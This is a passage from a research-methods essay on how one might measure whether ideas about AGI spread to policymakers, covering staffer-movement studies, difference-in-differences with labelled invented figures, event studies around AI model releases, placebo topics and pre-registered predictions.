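A comparison group is essential too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 attendees at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, whose average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. They were already very worried beforehand, and some may have moved their answers towards what they thought the speakers wanted. Without a similar group that didn't attend, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments.

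No published framing experiment on AGI appears to have used officials as participants, though some surveys on AI have. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports two survey rounds, from 2022 and 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals that included questions about AGI. If researchers split a group of that size into two equal groups and about half of each supported an AGI programme, a difference of less than 19 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

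### Staff who change offices

Payroll records let researchers track staffers who may carry ideas from one office to another. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) follows about 2,800 staffers who moved between U.S. House offices from 2016 to 2022, and estimates that staff account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between more and less productive offices. An office's output changed as soon as a staffer joined, with no sign of a change beforehand. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) also concludes that staff have substantial effects of their own on what members produce and which policies they prefer.

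Kao and Ji found that politicians mattered much more than their staff on left-right questions, but that staff accounted for about 80% of the ideological differences between offices on less partisan questions. Interest in AGI has no obvious party split in Congress, so a staffer who cares about it may have unusual influence.

The economics writer Nicholas Decker used this design in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* to study how AI use spreads. He ran speeches and bills through an AI detector and reported that staffers who changed offices took their use of AI with them. He has since withdrawn that finding because his calculation hadn't accounted for the general rise in AI use, and once he corrected it, there was no evidence for the claim. The claim is still in the article's introduction, so other people may keep repeating it.

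The same mistake would be easy to make with AGI. Suppose some offices hire former fellows from a programme that places people interested in AI safety. If every office is talking about AGI more each year, those offices will talk about it more after the hire even if the fellows never mention it. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the rise in similar offices that hired someone else:

effect = (hiring offices after − hiring offices before) − (other offices after − other offices before)

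These invented figures give the share of an office's statements on AI that mention AGI:

| | Year before the hire | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 offices that hired a former fellow | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| 40 similar offices that hired someone else | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

The estimated effect is 4 points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 10. The lower estimate assumes that the first group would have risen by 6 points without the fellows. That assumption is doubtful if members of Congress hired fellows because they had become interested in AGI.

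Earlier years provide a partial check. Suppose mentions had risen from 1% to 4% in the hiring offices during the year before the hire, and from 2% to 3% in the others. Mentions were already rising 2 points a year faster in the hiring offices, so perhaps half of the 4 points would have come without the hire. Even if the two groups had followed similar trends before the hire, a member might have become interested in AGI that same month, and this check can't rule that out.

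If a fellow changes a member's statements, that might only be because the fellow now writes them. To see whether the member adopted the idea, researchers could look at the member's unscripted questions in hearings and at what the office says after the fellow leaves. To estimate effects beyond statements, they would have to repeat the calculation with votes, bills or money.

### Publication dates

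An event study could measure how share prices, mentions of AGI in Congress or forecasters' timelines change after an essay is published. But AI companies release models so often that it is hard to separate the effect of the essay from the effect of a release.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied bond yields around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, with a window of 15 trading days on each side. Those windows add up to about 1,450 days in a period with only about 700 trading days, so an average day falls inside two of them. He dealt with the overlap by estimating all the windows together:

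change on day t = usual daily drift + the sum of the typical effects of all releases near day t + noise

Here the typical effect depends only on how many days day t falls before or after a release. This works if the effects of neighbouring releases are additive.

The choice of events can also determine the result. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases of mostly closed models. Björkegren found the same fall of roughly 0.1 percentage points for closed models, but a rise of about the same size for open ones, which anyone can download and modify, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. He also found no meaningful difference based on whether forecasters had changed their predicted date for AGI, so it would be risky to infer investors' views on AGI from the bond market's reaction.

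Unrelated news partly averages out across 47 releases, but *Situational Awareness* came out only once, on 4 June 2024. The same window around that date includes the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 May and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. *AI 2027* is even less suited to a study of prices. It appeared on 3 April 2025, when American shares fell by almost 5% after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs the day before.

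Researchers would do better to choose an outcome that a model release or a tariff couldn't cause. *AI 2027* features an invented company called OpenBrain, so a rise in officials' references to OpenBrain would be due to the scenario. Such a rise would establish exposure and perhaps some adoption. Researchers mostly can't establish an effect, because a government budget can take a year or more to change, and by then many other things will have happened.

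### Placebos, distant countries and sealed predictions

A placebo concept is an idea from the same writers that shouldn't spread by the route under study. For example, Bostrom has written about supervolcanoes as well as AI. If an office that hires an AI fellow starts talking more about both, the member has probably become interested in catastrophes in general. Supervolcanoes are a better placebo than Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, because officials hardly ever mention that argument, even if they have read about it. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues used a placebo policy by asking towns about electronic procurement, which the session hadn't covered, and found that the session had no effect on it.

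Researchers should test directly whether mentions of AGI rose more than mentions of the placebo topic. Gelman (2018) warns against the common mistake of comparing the statistical significance of two results instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose mentions of AGI rise by 4 points and mentions of supervolcanoes, the placebo, rise by 2, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. Only the first rise is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.5 (if the errors are independent), so the data can't show that AGI spread any more than the placebo did.

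Another design compares countries whose officials have had close contact with AI safety writers to countries whose officials have had little. Suppose the share of government strategies mentioning AGI rises from 5% to 45% in the first group and from 5% to 35% in the second. About three-quarters of the rise in the first group would probably have happened without the contact. Countries with close contact also tend to be rich, English-speaking or home to AI companies, which might explain the remaining 10 points. A government without such contact can still copy the American strategy, which would make the influence of the original contact look too small.

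Researchers can also register predictions before archives open. Someone who thinks ideas about AGI led to the 2022 chip controls might give a 70% chance that the White House's internal technology strategy from 2021 discusses AI that matches human abilities. Someone who thinks rivalry with China was enough to explain the controls might give a 15% chance. If the strategy does discuss such AI, the likelihood ratio in favour of the AGI explanation is about 4.7, and if it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.35. The public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030, although this document may stay classified for longer.

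The registration should specify which documents count and what wording qualifies, because anyone who searches thousands of pages afterwards will find something that sounds like AGI. It should also list every prediction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses for their three experiments. If all 69 had been false, the usual 5% threshold would still have produced three or four false positives on average, and the public list lets readers allow for them.
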